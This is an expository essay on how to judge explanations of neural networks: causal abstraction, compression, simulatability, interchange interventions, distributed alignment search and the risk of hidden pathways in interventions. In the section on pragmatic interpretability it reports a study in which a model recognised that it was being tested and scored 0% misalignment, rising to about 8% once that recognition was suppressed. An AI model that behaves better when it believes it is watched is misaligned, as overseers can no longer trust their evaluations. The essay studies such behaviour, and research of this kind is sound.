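# Matching types of explanation to interpretability goals: causal abstraction, compression and simulation

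## What counts as explaining a neural network, and for what purpose?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. A training procedure uses examples to adjust the weights until the program does its task well, and no programmer writes down the resulting rules. Interpretability is the study of how such programs work. Researchers in one branch, mechanistic interpretability, look inside the network for the steps that lead from input to output.

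An engineer can read every weight in a neural network, record every intermediate number it computes (an activation) and rerun it as often as she likes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers in this sense already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but don't understand it, because those facts are opaque to humans. An explanation therefore has to leave out most of these facts, and which ones it can leave out depends on its purpose.

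People want explanations of neural networks for different purposes. An engineer who wants to edit or steer a network needs to know which part to change and what else will change with it. Someone who needs a guarantee, say that the network never errs on a certain class of inputs, wants a proof short enough to check. Others want to compress the network or predict what it will do in untested situations. A chess player may want to extract knowledge that the network has learned and people lack. An engineer trying to cut running costs may want only a faster, cheaper computation that can replace part of the network.

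Researchers have three formal accounts of what makes an explanation good. On the causal account, an explanation is a simpler causal model (the high-level model), such as an algorithm with a few variables. It is good if interventions on the network being explained (the target network) and the matching interventions on the model have matching effects, a relation called causal abstraction. On the compression account, an explanation is good if the total number of bits needed to write it down and correct its errors is small. On the third account, usually called simulatability, an explanation is good if an observer predicts the network's outputs better with it than without it.

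Definitions in the literature tend to require several properties at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a mechanistic explanation to be localized, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. It adds that any such explanation is relative to one behaviour and one distribution of examples, so an account of how a model copies names doesn't explain how it refuses unsafe requests. That seems right, but a single account may not have all four properties.

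### A network as a causal model

A causal model consists of a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism. The mechanism is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of other variables, called its parents. We run the model by setting the variables that have no parents and then computing the rest in order. We intervene on the model by replacing one variable's mechanism with a constant and leaving the other mechanisms unchanged.

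A neural network fits this definition. Its variables are the inputs, the activations and the output, and its mechanisms are the sums and simple nonlinear functions that compute each layer from the one before. Intervening means overwriting a number in memory during a run. Geiger and colleagues contrast this with weather, brains and economies, where scientists cannot measure or set the small-scale variables so exactly. Two kinds of intervention are common. An ablation removes a part of the network, or replaces its value, to see what depends on it. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input while giving one part the value it takes on another input, so that the part only holds values the network can produce by itself.

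*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder, which ranks causal questions by difficulty, and illustrates it with refusal, a chatbot's habit of declining harmful requests. On the bottom rung, a researcher checks whether activations in a given layer correlate with refusal. If they do, she can claim that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer helps cause it. On the second rung, she overwrites the activations and measures the refusal rate. A change shows that intervening there works under the conditions she tested, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that her edit will still work against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusal). On the top rung, she takes one prompt the chatbot complied with and looks for the change to the activations that would have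 made it refuse.

Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues think interpretability papers routinely make this mistake. One of their examples is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features. These features reconstruct the activations well, which is bottom-rung evidence, but the tool's users then speak as if they had found the network's own unique set of concepts.

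### Queries, candidates and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the dependence on purpose into a formula. (The title recalls a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got "significant" brain activity out of the standard analysis.) In this scheme an explanation is a stand-in for the network, and its job is to supply answers to some collection of questions. The researcher chooses three things. She chooses the query set, along with a probability distribution $\mu$ over it that says how much weight each question carries. She chooses a class $\mathcal{E}$ of explanations she is willing to consider, such as linear classifiers or small subgraphs of the network. And she chooses an error measure $D$, which scores the distance between the true answer and the one the explanation supplies. The risk of an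 explanation $e$ is its average error:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\, D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big) \,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the target network together with the inputs of interest, $q(N)$ is the true answer to question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that $e$ gives. The best explanation is the member of $\mathcal{E}$ with the lowest risk. If even that one has a high risk, $\mathcal{E}$ was the wrong set to search. If several members tie for the lowest risk, the task does not single out one explanation, and a report should name all of them.

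Several familiar scores are special cases. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations; its queries are observational and its error is the misclassification rate. Researchers score a circuit, a subgraph thought to perform the task, by ablating everything outside it and comparing the outputs before and after. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions whose outcome a high-level model predicts correctly. It equals $1 - L_\mu$ when $\mu$ is uniform over interchange interventions and $D$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

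The choice of $\mu$ reflects the researcher's purpose. Describing what a network does on familiar data requires answers to observational questions, while controlling it requires answers about interventions. Prediction requires answers about new inputs, including out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind not used to find or test the explanation. *The Dead Salmons* concludes that a network has no single correct explanation until the researcher makes these choices, after which the best explanation is an objective matter. Asking fewer questions does not make it easier to choose between explanations, because dropping questions can enlarge but never shrink the set of explanations that answer all the remaining ones correctly.

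A low risk may not be evidence of what a network has learned. In one of the paper's experiments, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews using the layers of BERT, a language model, and other probes did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. At every layer, the trained model's probes were much more accurate than guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the random copies' probes. It was therefore no evidence that training had put the sentiment information there.

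The formula does not fit every purpose. The risk is an average, but a proof needs the worst case, because a single bad input breaks a guarantee. Compression and speed mostly constrain $\mathcal{E}$, by limiting bits or operations. For forecasting, the formula applies as it stands if a program makes the forecast. If a person makes it, the explanation has to be judged by the answer that person gives after reading it. *The Dead Salmons* leaves studies of human usability outside its scope, but it cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts. An explanation could therefore have zero risk and still be too complex for anyone to use.

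### One circuit, three pairings

A small circuit illustrates the role of the query set. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit with four input bits, A1 to A4. Gate B1 outputs 1 when A1 and A2 are equal and 0 when they differ. B2 does the same for A3 and A4, and gate C does the same for B1 and B2. The final output is therefore 1 when both pairs of inputs match or both pairs differ. Psychologists use a version of this task with pictures to test for abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but other primates have not shown that they can.

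Treat the circuit as the target network, and suppose that a researcher does not know its wiring. Four inputs split into two pairs in three ways: A1 with A2, A1 with A3, or A1 with A4, the remaining two forming the other pair. Each split gives a candidate algorithm, and all three compute the same function. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the equality of two bits *a* and *b* is 1 + *a* + *b*, so

$$C = 1 + (1 + A_1 + A_2) + (1 + A_3 + A_4) = 1 + A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_4.$$

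The output no longer depends on how the inputs are paired. It is 1 exactly when the number of ones is even, which happens on 8 of the 16 inputs.

Knowing the pairing doesn't help an observer predict these 16 outputs, because counting the ones and checking whether the total is even predicts all of them correctly. So does each of the three algorithms.

Description length does not separate the pairings either. Relabeling the inputs turns one algorithm into another, so all three take the same number of bits. The counting rule doesn't use a pairing, and if the goal is only to describe the table of inputs and outputs, specifying one of the three pairings adds about 1.6 bits ($\log_2 3$) with no benefit. If the goal is to describe the values of B1 and B2 as well, specifying the right pairing makes up for those bits, because a wrong pairing would require more bits to correct errors.

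Interventions can distinguish the pairings. When the circuit runs on 0000, B1, B2 and the output are all 1. If we then give B1 the value it takes on 0100, where A1 and A2 differ, B1 becomes 0 and the output flips to 0. A researcher who believed that B1 compares A1 with A3, or A1 with A4, would have predicted no change, since both of those pairs match on 0100. This single interchange intervention therefore refutes both wrong candidates. Over all 256 combinations of two inputs, each wrong candidate predicts the result of this swap correctly half the time, giving an IIA of 50%, about the same as random guessing.

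An engineer with the wrong pairing would also mispredict the effect of an edit. Forcing B1 to 1 makes the output indicate whether A3 and A4 match. If she thinks that B2 compares A2 with A4, she will expect the output to indicate whether those two bits match, and she will be wrong on 8 of the 16 inputs.

The choice of pairing affects predictions once each input can take three values, *a*, *b* or *c*, with the gates still testing for equality. On the input *a, a, b, c*, the true pairing gives one match and one mismatch, so the output is 0. Both wrong pairings give two mismatches and predict 1. The pairings differ only on inputs that contain all three symbols, so no test on two-valued inputs could have revealed the difference.

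| Candidate | Errors on the 16 two-valued inputs | Errors when swapping B1 (256 cases) | Errors on the 81 three-valued inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 with A2, A3 with A4 (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 with A3, A2 with A4 | 0 | 128 | 24 |
| A1 with A4, A2 with A3 | 0 | 128 | 24 |
| Count the ones | 0 | no prediction | no prediction |

The last column rests on the assumption that the network still checks for equality when an unfamiliar symbol arrives, which the swaps did not test. The middle column rests on the assumption that the researcher has already settled which part of the network corresponds to B1. In a real network, an alignment map specifies this correspondence by translating internal states into the variables of the high-level model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if there are no limits on the map, almost any algorithm can be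 made to match the network.

### Is there one right explanation?

Realists hold that there is a fact about which algorithm a network runs, and that interpretability is the search for it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a version of this view. They argue that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation", in the computations it performs over its learned representations. A candidate explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's own, layer by layer. If it only reproduces the outputs, it has only behavioural faithfulness. The counting rule and both wrong pairings reproduce the outputs perfectly but fail the test of explanatory faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also tie explanation to compression, though they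 rightly note that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

Their realism comes with an assumption they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They accept that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if this principle is false. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) tries to rely less on the principle. Its formal results do not assume it, and if a network's components have no simpler interpretation, the search for a shorter description fails and the researcher learns that there isn't one.

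Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single true way to divide a network into parts. They quote the ambition of "carving neural networks at their joints" from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), and reply that biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one. Many researchers see a defect when a sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several finer ones at a different setting, but Williams and colleagues think this is to be expected if different divisions suit different aims.

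The four-bit circuit partly supports both sides. Once someone has named B1, which inputs it compares is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. But the choice to describe the circuit in terms of B1, counting ones, or the underlying transistors does depend on the purpose of the explanation. *The Dead Salmons* adds that anyone who claims to have found the true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others, a requirement that realists should welcome.

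Pragmatists go further and prefer to judge the work by its uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. Nanda (2025) also explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Their main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, the measured rate rose to roughly 8%. This did not require an account of the whole network. The DeepMind team now wants every project to be judged on a proxy task, an objective test on which success would be real evidence of progress towards safety. It regrets having spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by measures of reconstruction and sparsity.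 When it tried a practical test, it predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would hold up better on out-of-distribution inputs, but this turned out to be largely false.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* answers that full understanding is still worth pursuing, partly because knowledge of mechanisms helps most when rival hypotheses are hard to tell apart. Joshi and colleagues make what seems a stronger point, that success on a proxy task only shows success under that task's conditions, and that we need a causal account to say when it will carry over. The steering result, for example, answers an interventional question about one model on one set of tests, but by itself gives little reason to expect the same technique to work on the next model.

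*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) instead proposes ranking explanations by general marks of quality. It starts from a case in which two research groups, working on the same algorithmic task, produced apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science and give each a formula. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation assigns to the data its makers used, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data they had not seen. Conciseness is measured by description length. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases its log accuracy minus its complexity. These criteria apply only to explanations that are already causal and falsifiable, so the proposal includes something like each of the three formal accounts.

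The list is useful, but its criteria cannot always decide between explanations. Given only the 16 inputs and outputs, the three pairings necessarily score equally on accuracy, conciseness and the other criteria, because relabelling the inputs turns one pairing into another without changing the data. If the data also include the results of interventions, accuracy is enough to decide between them.

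In *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) makes the boldest claim, that all explanation of AI systems is causal. Karimi groups the field's aims into six questions: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate it, how the model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a given decision, and why the decision would have differed on another input. Karimi then presents two theorems. The first is that anyone who has the true causal model can answer all six questions, under standard assumptions such as no hidden common causes. The second is that any model that differs from the true one gives a wrong answer to at least one of them.

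The second theorem is weaker than it sounds because its conclusion follows in one step from Karimi's assumption that the six questions form a "separating family", meaning that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of them. The theorem also concerns someone who needs exact answers to all six questions. Someone who only needs to predict the four-bit circuit's output on its 16 inputs can do so by counting ones. Karimi defends the theorems as an ideal to approximate, and grants that correlational explanations may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies. On this view, how much causal grounding an explanation needs depends on the stakeholder's objective, which is close to the pragmatists' position.

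Geiger and colleagues, who built much of the causal theory, do not claim that a causal match suffices for every purpose either. They find it hard to see what more anyone could need to explain one fixed behaviour of one network at one time. But people are almost never in that position. They have seen a small sample of what the network does, they want to know how it will behave after further training, and the "task" is usually open-ended and only partly specified. For those aims, Geiger and colleagues want stricter limits on how the algorithm maps onto the network, and they expect the right limits to depend on the kind of system and task.

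## What must an explanation get right to guide interventions?

An engineer who wants to change a network needs to know what will happen if she sets a particular part to a particular value. An explanation that lets her predict this correctly is enough to plan the change, but one that only describes ordinary runs may not be. Causal abstraction expresses this requirement as a simple equation, and the hard part is deciding which interventions the equation must hold for.

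### Two routes to one answer

Treat the target network $L$ and the high-level model $H$ as causal models. Let $\mathrm{Run}(L)$ be the values that all of $L$'s variables take when it runs, and let $L_i$ be the network after intervention $i$. Two functions connect the levels. The alignment map $\tau$ translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the high-level model, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the high-level model. Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call $H$ an exact transformation of $L$ if

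$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ to which $\omega$ applies. A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or she can translate the intervention and run the high-level model. Both routes must lead to the same state.

The equation compares complete states, so an explanation must get the intermediate variables right as well as the output. But $\omega$ need not apply to every intervention, so an explanation can satisfy the equation perfectly and still give the engineer no information about the change she wants to make.

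In the simplest case, each high-level variable corresponds to its own group of network variables. The groups don't overlap, and some network variables may belong to no group. Each group has a function that maps its variables' values to a value of the corresponding high-level variable. These functions determine $\tau$ and $\omega$, and if the equation holds for them, $H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$. Here $\omega$ applies only to interventions that set whole groups, so setting one neuron in a group of four has no counterpart in the high-level model.

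### A network that implements the equality circuit

The same paper gives a small hand-built network that implements the equality circuit, the one that checks whether two pairs of bits both match or both differ. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The first hidden layer is

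$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).$$

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ match, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two units is 1. The sum $p = h_1 + h_2$ is therefore 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and $q = h_3 + h_4$ does the same job for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p - q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q - p)$, $p$ and $q$, and the output unit combines them:

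$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big).$$

When both pairs match, $y$ is 0. When both differ, the weighted sum is −1.98 and ReLU turns it into 0. When one pair matches and the other doesn't, $y$ is 0.01. (The paper prints the weight 0.99 without its minus sign. With a plus sign the network would fail on the four inputs where both pairs differ.)

In the alignment, B1 corresponds to $h_1$ and $h_2$, and is 1 when they are equal. B2 corresponds to $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way. The circuit's output C corresponds to $y$, and is 1 when $y$ is 0. No variable in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer.

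Suppose the base input is 0000, the source input is 1100, and we set $h_1$ and $h_2$ to their values on the source. The first two bits of 1100 match, so both values are 0, the same as on the base, and C stays at 1. A researcher who thinks the network compares input 1 with input 3, and input 2 with input 4, would wrongly predict that C falls to 0. Inputs 1 and 3 differ on 1100, so she would expect the swap to turn the first comparison into a mismatch while the second remains a match.

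Ordinary runs can't reveal her mistake because her errors cancel. On 1100, she believes that both comparisons find a mismatch when both find a match, but the output is the same either way. The swap transfers only one comparison, so the errors no longer cancel and she predicts the wrong output.

A researcher can check every possible swap in a network this small. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues build a larger version whose inputs are three shapes instead of two bits. It has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one intermediate variable and 531,441 for swapping both. Their code confirms that the equation holds for all of them.

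### When the variables are not in the neurons

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes the AND of two bits. Its two hidden values are the input bits rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. This gives the right answer on all four inputs.

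Suppose a researcher treats the first hidden value as the first bit. The hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 on the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on (1, 1). She uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replaces the base's first hidden value with the source's. This should turn the first bit into a 1 and the output into "true". Instead, the hidden values become 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The swap fails only because she used the wrong coordinates. If she undoes the rotation first, the two coordinates are the two bits. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back then gives 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as AND requires.

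An invertible change of variables like this one is a translation. If $H$ is a constructive abstraction of the network after a translation, it is an abstraction under translation, and Geiger and colleagues hold that this is what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. A second circuit in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* shows how permissive the definition is. It has the same four inputs and the same output as the equality circuit, but different parts in between. D1 is 1 when A1 and A2 match, but no other part uses it. D2 computes the entire answer directly from the four inputs, and C copies D2.

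Forcing D1 to 0 or 1 doesn't change the output on any input, even though D1 holds exactly the information that B1 holds in the equality circuit and a probe would read it perfectly.

A translation nevertheless turns this circuit into the equality circuit. It defines B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. Forcing B1 to 1 then corresponds to the more complicated operation of fixing D1 at 1 and replacing D2's mechanism with one that compares only A3 and A4. The output now depends on the second pair alone, as the high-level model predicts, but only because of the change to D2.

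Geiger and colleagues accept that the second circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since every intervention on the algorithm has a matching operation on the circuit. They also grant that many people will feel it doesn't, which they attribute to what people want from a good explanation. The engineer has a practical reason to feel the same way. She could take "The network first checks whether A1 and A2 match" as advice to edit the part that holds the result of that check, which would be useless in this circuit. She needs the alignment map as well as the algorithm, and the map has to use operations she can carry out. With a rotation, she only has to overwrite one layer's activations.

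Definitions of abstraction often specify in advance which translations between a network's states and an algorithm's variables are allowed, because without limits almost any algorithm would fit the network. *Parasite Features* (2026), for example, defines abstraction relative to a chosen family of invertible functions.

### Distributed alignment search

In the AND network the rotation was known in advance. In a trained network a researcher has to find it, and before 2023 she had to test groups of neurons one after another. Geiger and colleagues replaced this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation by gradient descent:

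1. The researcher writes down a high-level model and chooses one of its variables. She also chooses a layer of the network and a number of dimensions, $k$, in which to look for the variable.
2. She picks a base input and a source input, performs the swap on the high-level model, and records its output. This is the answer the network ought to give after the matching swap.
3. She runs the network on both inputs and records the layer's activations, $h_b$ and $h_s$.
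4. She multiplies both vectors by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates them into new coordinates. She then replaces the first $k$ coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, and rotates back.
5. The network continues its run on the base input from the new activations.
6. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ so that the recorded answer becomes more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.

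If $D$ is a diagonal matrix with $k$ ones followed by zeros, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the new activations are

$$\hat{h} = R^{-1}\big((I - D)\,R\,h_b + D\,R\,h_s\big).$$

After many such pairs, the researcher tests the finished rotation on pairs that the search did not use.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network they had trained on the equality task. The best rotation matched the circuit perfectly, with an IIA of 100%, whereas treating groups of neurons as the variables had not.

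They also got 100% from a language model that judges whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word. The high-level model had one intermediate variable, for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the part of the network matched to that variable turned out to contain separate representations of the two words. An engineer who thought she was changing only whether one word entails the other would really have been replacing both words. In the equality network, by contrast, the stored relation did not break down into representations of the objects being compared.

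Researchers using DAS must make several choices. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard version needs a manual search over $k$, the number of dimensions to swap. A later version, Boundless DAS, learns this number along with the rotation, but it can still fail. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers used it to look for the carry digit in two versions of a language model that does arithmetic step by step. They trained on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems and chose the best of three runs on another 256 pairs. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the exact expected answer in 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. Scores this low are a reason for an engineer not to rely on the dimensions it found, but they don't show whether the carry is somewhere else, has a form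 that no rotation can isolate, or was there and the search missed it.

### What the accuracy score measures

Let $P$ be a probability distribution over the interventions to which $\omega$ applies, and let "out" pick the output from a complete state. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define the score as

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{out}(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))) = \mathrm{out}(\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}))\big]\Big],$$

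where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

The score is less demanding than the equation for exact transformation because it ignores the intermediate variables. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises this kind of measure for using only the high-level model's output under the intervention, and not its variables, mechanisms or causal graph.

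An IIA score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Aligning B1 with D1 in the second circuit would give an IIA of 50%, even though swapping D1 never changes the output. The equality circuit predicts a change only when A1 and A2 match in exactly one of the base and source inputs. This happens in 128 of the 256 combinations, so the prediction is correct for the other 128.

Even a score of 100% covers only the interventions in $P$, and these are normally swaps. Geiger and colleagues are explicit about this. When a researcher builds the alignment map from swaps, she gives each group of neurons a high-level value only for the states that some input produces, and the map is undefined everywhere else. The hand-built network passes every swap, so it is a good place to see what happens outside that range:

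| Intervention on the hand-built network | Base input | C according to the high-level model | C in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $h_1$ and $h_2$ their values from 0100 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $h_1$ and $h_2$ both to 1 | 0000 | 1 | 0 |
| Set $h_1$ to 200 and $h_2$ to 0 | 0001 | 1 | 0 |
| Edit the weights so that the first pair always counts as different | 0000 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a swap, and the prediction is correct. No input sets both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 1. An engineer who extends the rule "equal values mean a match" to that state will expect the output to stay at 1, but $p$ is now 2 and the output $y$ is 0.02, so the network behaves as if the pair differed.

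In the third row, she pushes $h_1$ in its usual direction, but much further. Its normal value of 1 indicates a mismatch, both pairs differ, and C is 1. When $h_1$ exceeds 199, the small gap between 1 and 0.99 outweighs everything else and C drops to 0.

The last row is the biggest obstacle to turning a swap into a permanent edit. The network has no constant terms, so on the input 0000 every unit is 0 whatever the weights are, and C is 1. Therefore, no edit to the weights can reproduce the effect of the swap in the first row.

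### States the network never reaches

An ordinary swap can also put a network into an unfamiliar state, because it takes some coordinates from the source and the rest from the base. The network produces both sets of values without intervention, but it may never produce them together. The hand-built network avoids this because its two pairs of inputs vary independently, so every combination occurs on some input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that some swap will leave the region of states that a network reaches unless that region is a box lined up with the coordinates. For example, if the region is a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin, the points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ and the second of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$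 from the centre and so outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues then looked for the effect in practice, testing Boundless DAS, sparse autoencoders, and mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes of activations. All three moved activations further from the natural distribution than natural variation alone would explain.

An intervention that puts the network in an unfamiliar state is harmless for most purposes if the change lies in a direction that the later layers ignore. It is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with three ReLU units and two classes, A and B, where a positive total means A. They take a class-B state and add the average difference between the classes. The total rises from 0 to 0.5, but all of the increase comes from the third unit, which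 is always 0 on natural inputs. The patch therefore changes the classification to A without showing what makes a natural input an A. When they move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states, the effect disappears.

Tests can also miss the side effects. In an extended version with a third class, C, the same patched state counts as an A until a value supplied by the context rises above 0.75. It then becomes a C, although no natural state would at that level. An engineer who tested her intervention only in contexts below 0.75 would think it safe.

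IIA reveals little of this. In another experiment, Grant and colleagues trained alignments on artificial data with ten classes, some with the usual DAS objective and some with an objective that pulls each patched state towards natural states with the same variable values. Both kinds had an IIA above 99%, but the usual objective left the patched states more than four times as far from the natural ones (0.032 against 0.007 on a standard measure of distance between distributions). When they applied the alignments to classes not used in training, a larger distance went with a lower IIA and accounted for 73% of the variation.

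These examples show that hidden pathways can mislead, but in a real network nobody knows which successful interventions rely on them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this by adding their own hidden pathways, made of small sets of units, to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each added unit fires only when activity in some direction exceeds its maximum on the test prompts, so without an intervention the models answered those prompts as before. After each intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the added units off and check whether the result still held. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and making a verb agree with its subject.

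When Liu and Chen trained DAS on a model with planted pathways, it usually relied on those pathways in the pronoun task. For the three designs in which individual units visibly leave their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. On verb agreement, the share varied much more, from under 1% in some GPT-2 runs to 76% in some Qwen2.5-7B runs. When they prevented DAS from using the part of the activations that held the real signal, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the pronoun examples, mostly through planted units.

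Rejecting interventions that land far from natural states failed as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, the two most common distance measures did worse than chance at picking out the false successes, which tended to lie closer to natural states than the real ones. Liu and Chen suggest this may be because a planted pathway lets a small push change the decision, whereas the real mechanism often needs a larger one. A better test was to hold downstream units within their normal range and measure how much of the effect remained. They also added a penalty for unnatural downstream activity to the DAS objective in GPT-2. On the pronoun task, this cut the share of successes that relied on planted units from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

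None of this shows that such pathways are common, which researchers had already disputed. In models without planted units, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions depended on units outside their normal range. The share was much higher, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement, in an unusual test where Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main signal in Qwen2.5-7B. However, their check caught 80–94% of the false successes when planted units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. The low rates in standard interventions therefore suggest that hidden pathways rarely rely on out-of-range units, but they provide almost no evidence about pathways that rely on unnatural combinations of in-range units.

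Liu and Chen add that a hidden pathway may be acceptable to someone who claims only that an intervention is *sufficient* to control behaviour. That is fair if she will use the same intervention in the same setting. If she wants to predict the effect of a different intervention, she needs to know the mechanism that the network normally uses.

### Steering

Engineers usually steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations and choosing the strength by trial. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that a successful analysis based on swapping activations between inputs implies some ability to control the network, but that the reverse doesn't hold. A steering vector may act on a part of the activations that has the same value for every input, and an analysis by swaps would miss it because swapping that part changes nothing. They suggest defining $\omega$ directly on steering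 interventions when control is the aim, though the resulting analysis may show how to control the network's reasoning without explaining that reasoning.

Recent work suggests that the effect of steering does not grow steadily with its strength. According to *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), natural activations sit in separate regions, and later layers tend to pull a disturbed activation back towards one of them. On this account, a small push has little effect, and a larger one works by moving the activation into a different region. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the harm from pushing too hard with a factor that reduces the model's general competence as its activations leave their usual range. If both are right, an effect measured at one strength does not reliably predict the effect at another.

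The directions with the strongest effects may also be the worst ones to steer with. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) uses second derivatives to find the directions in which a tiny change to the steering vector alters behaviour most. In experiments on three 7–8-billion-parameter models and four behaviours, covering 36 conditions, steering along these directions pushed behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. To guide steering, an explanation therefore needs to identify which way behaviour will change, as well as where the network is sensitive.

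### Editing the weights

A swap changes one layer during one run, but an edit to the weights applies to every later input, including text unrelated to the behaviour the engineer studied. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) therefore treats removing part of a weight matrix as a different intervention from setting activations to zero, and analyses it separately.

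Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, observe that researchers don't agree on which of several related definitions of abstraction suits which situation. They propose a stronger one, mechanism-level abstraction, which also requires each mechanism in the high-level model to correspond to a definite piece of the network. This seems closer to what someone who rewrites mechanisms needs, though they leave open how often it applies.

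An engineer can test edits directly. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) does this for three methods of splitting weight matrices into components. For each of 50 sets of target features, the researchers deleted the components that seemed most responsible, ran the model on a million tokens, and compared the change in the target features with the change in all the others. Two of the methods consistently concentrated the effect on the target more than a random edit would. Edits using the third were typically no better than random, and sometimes worse.

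## Does a perfect causal match show which algorithm a network runs?

Distributed alignment search looks for a variable by rotating a layer's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows the alignment map to be any invertible function. A researcher who suspects that networks store information in complicated ways has good reason to try complicated maps. However, Sutter and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if she allows every invertible function, a perfect match gives her no information about which algorithm the network runs.

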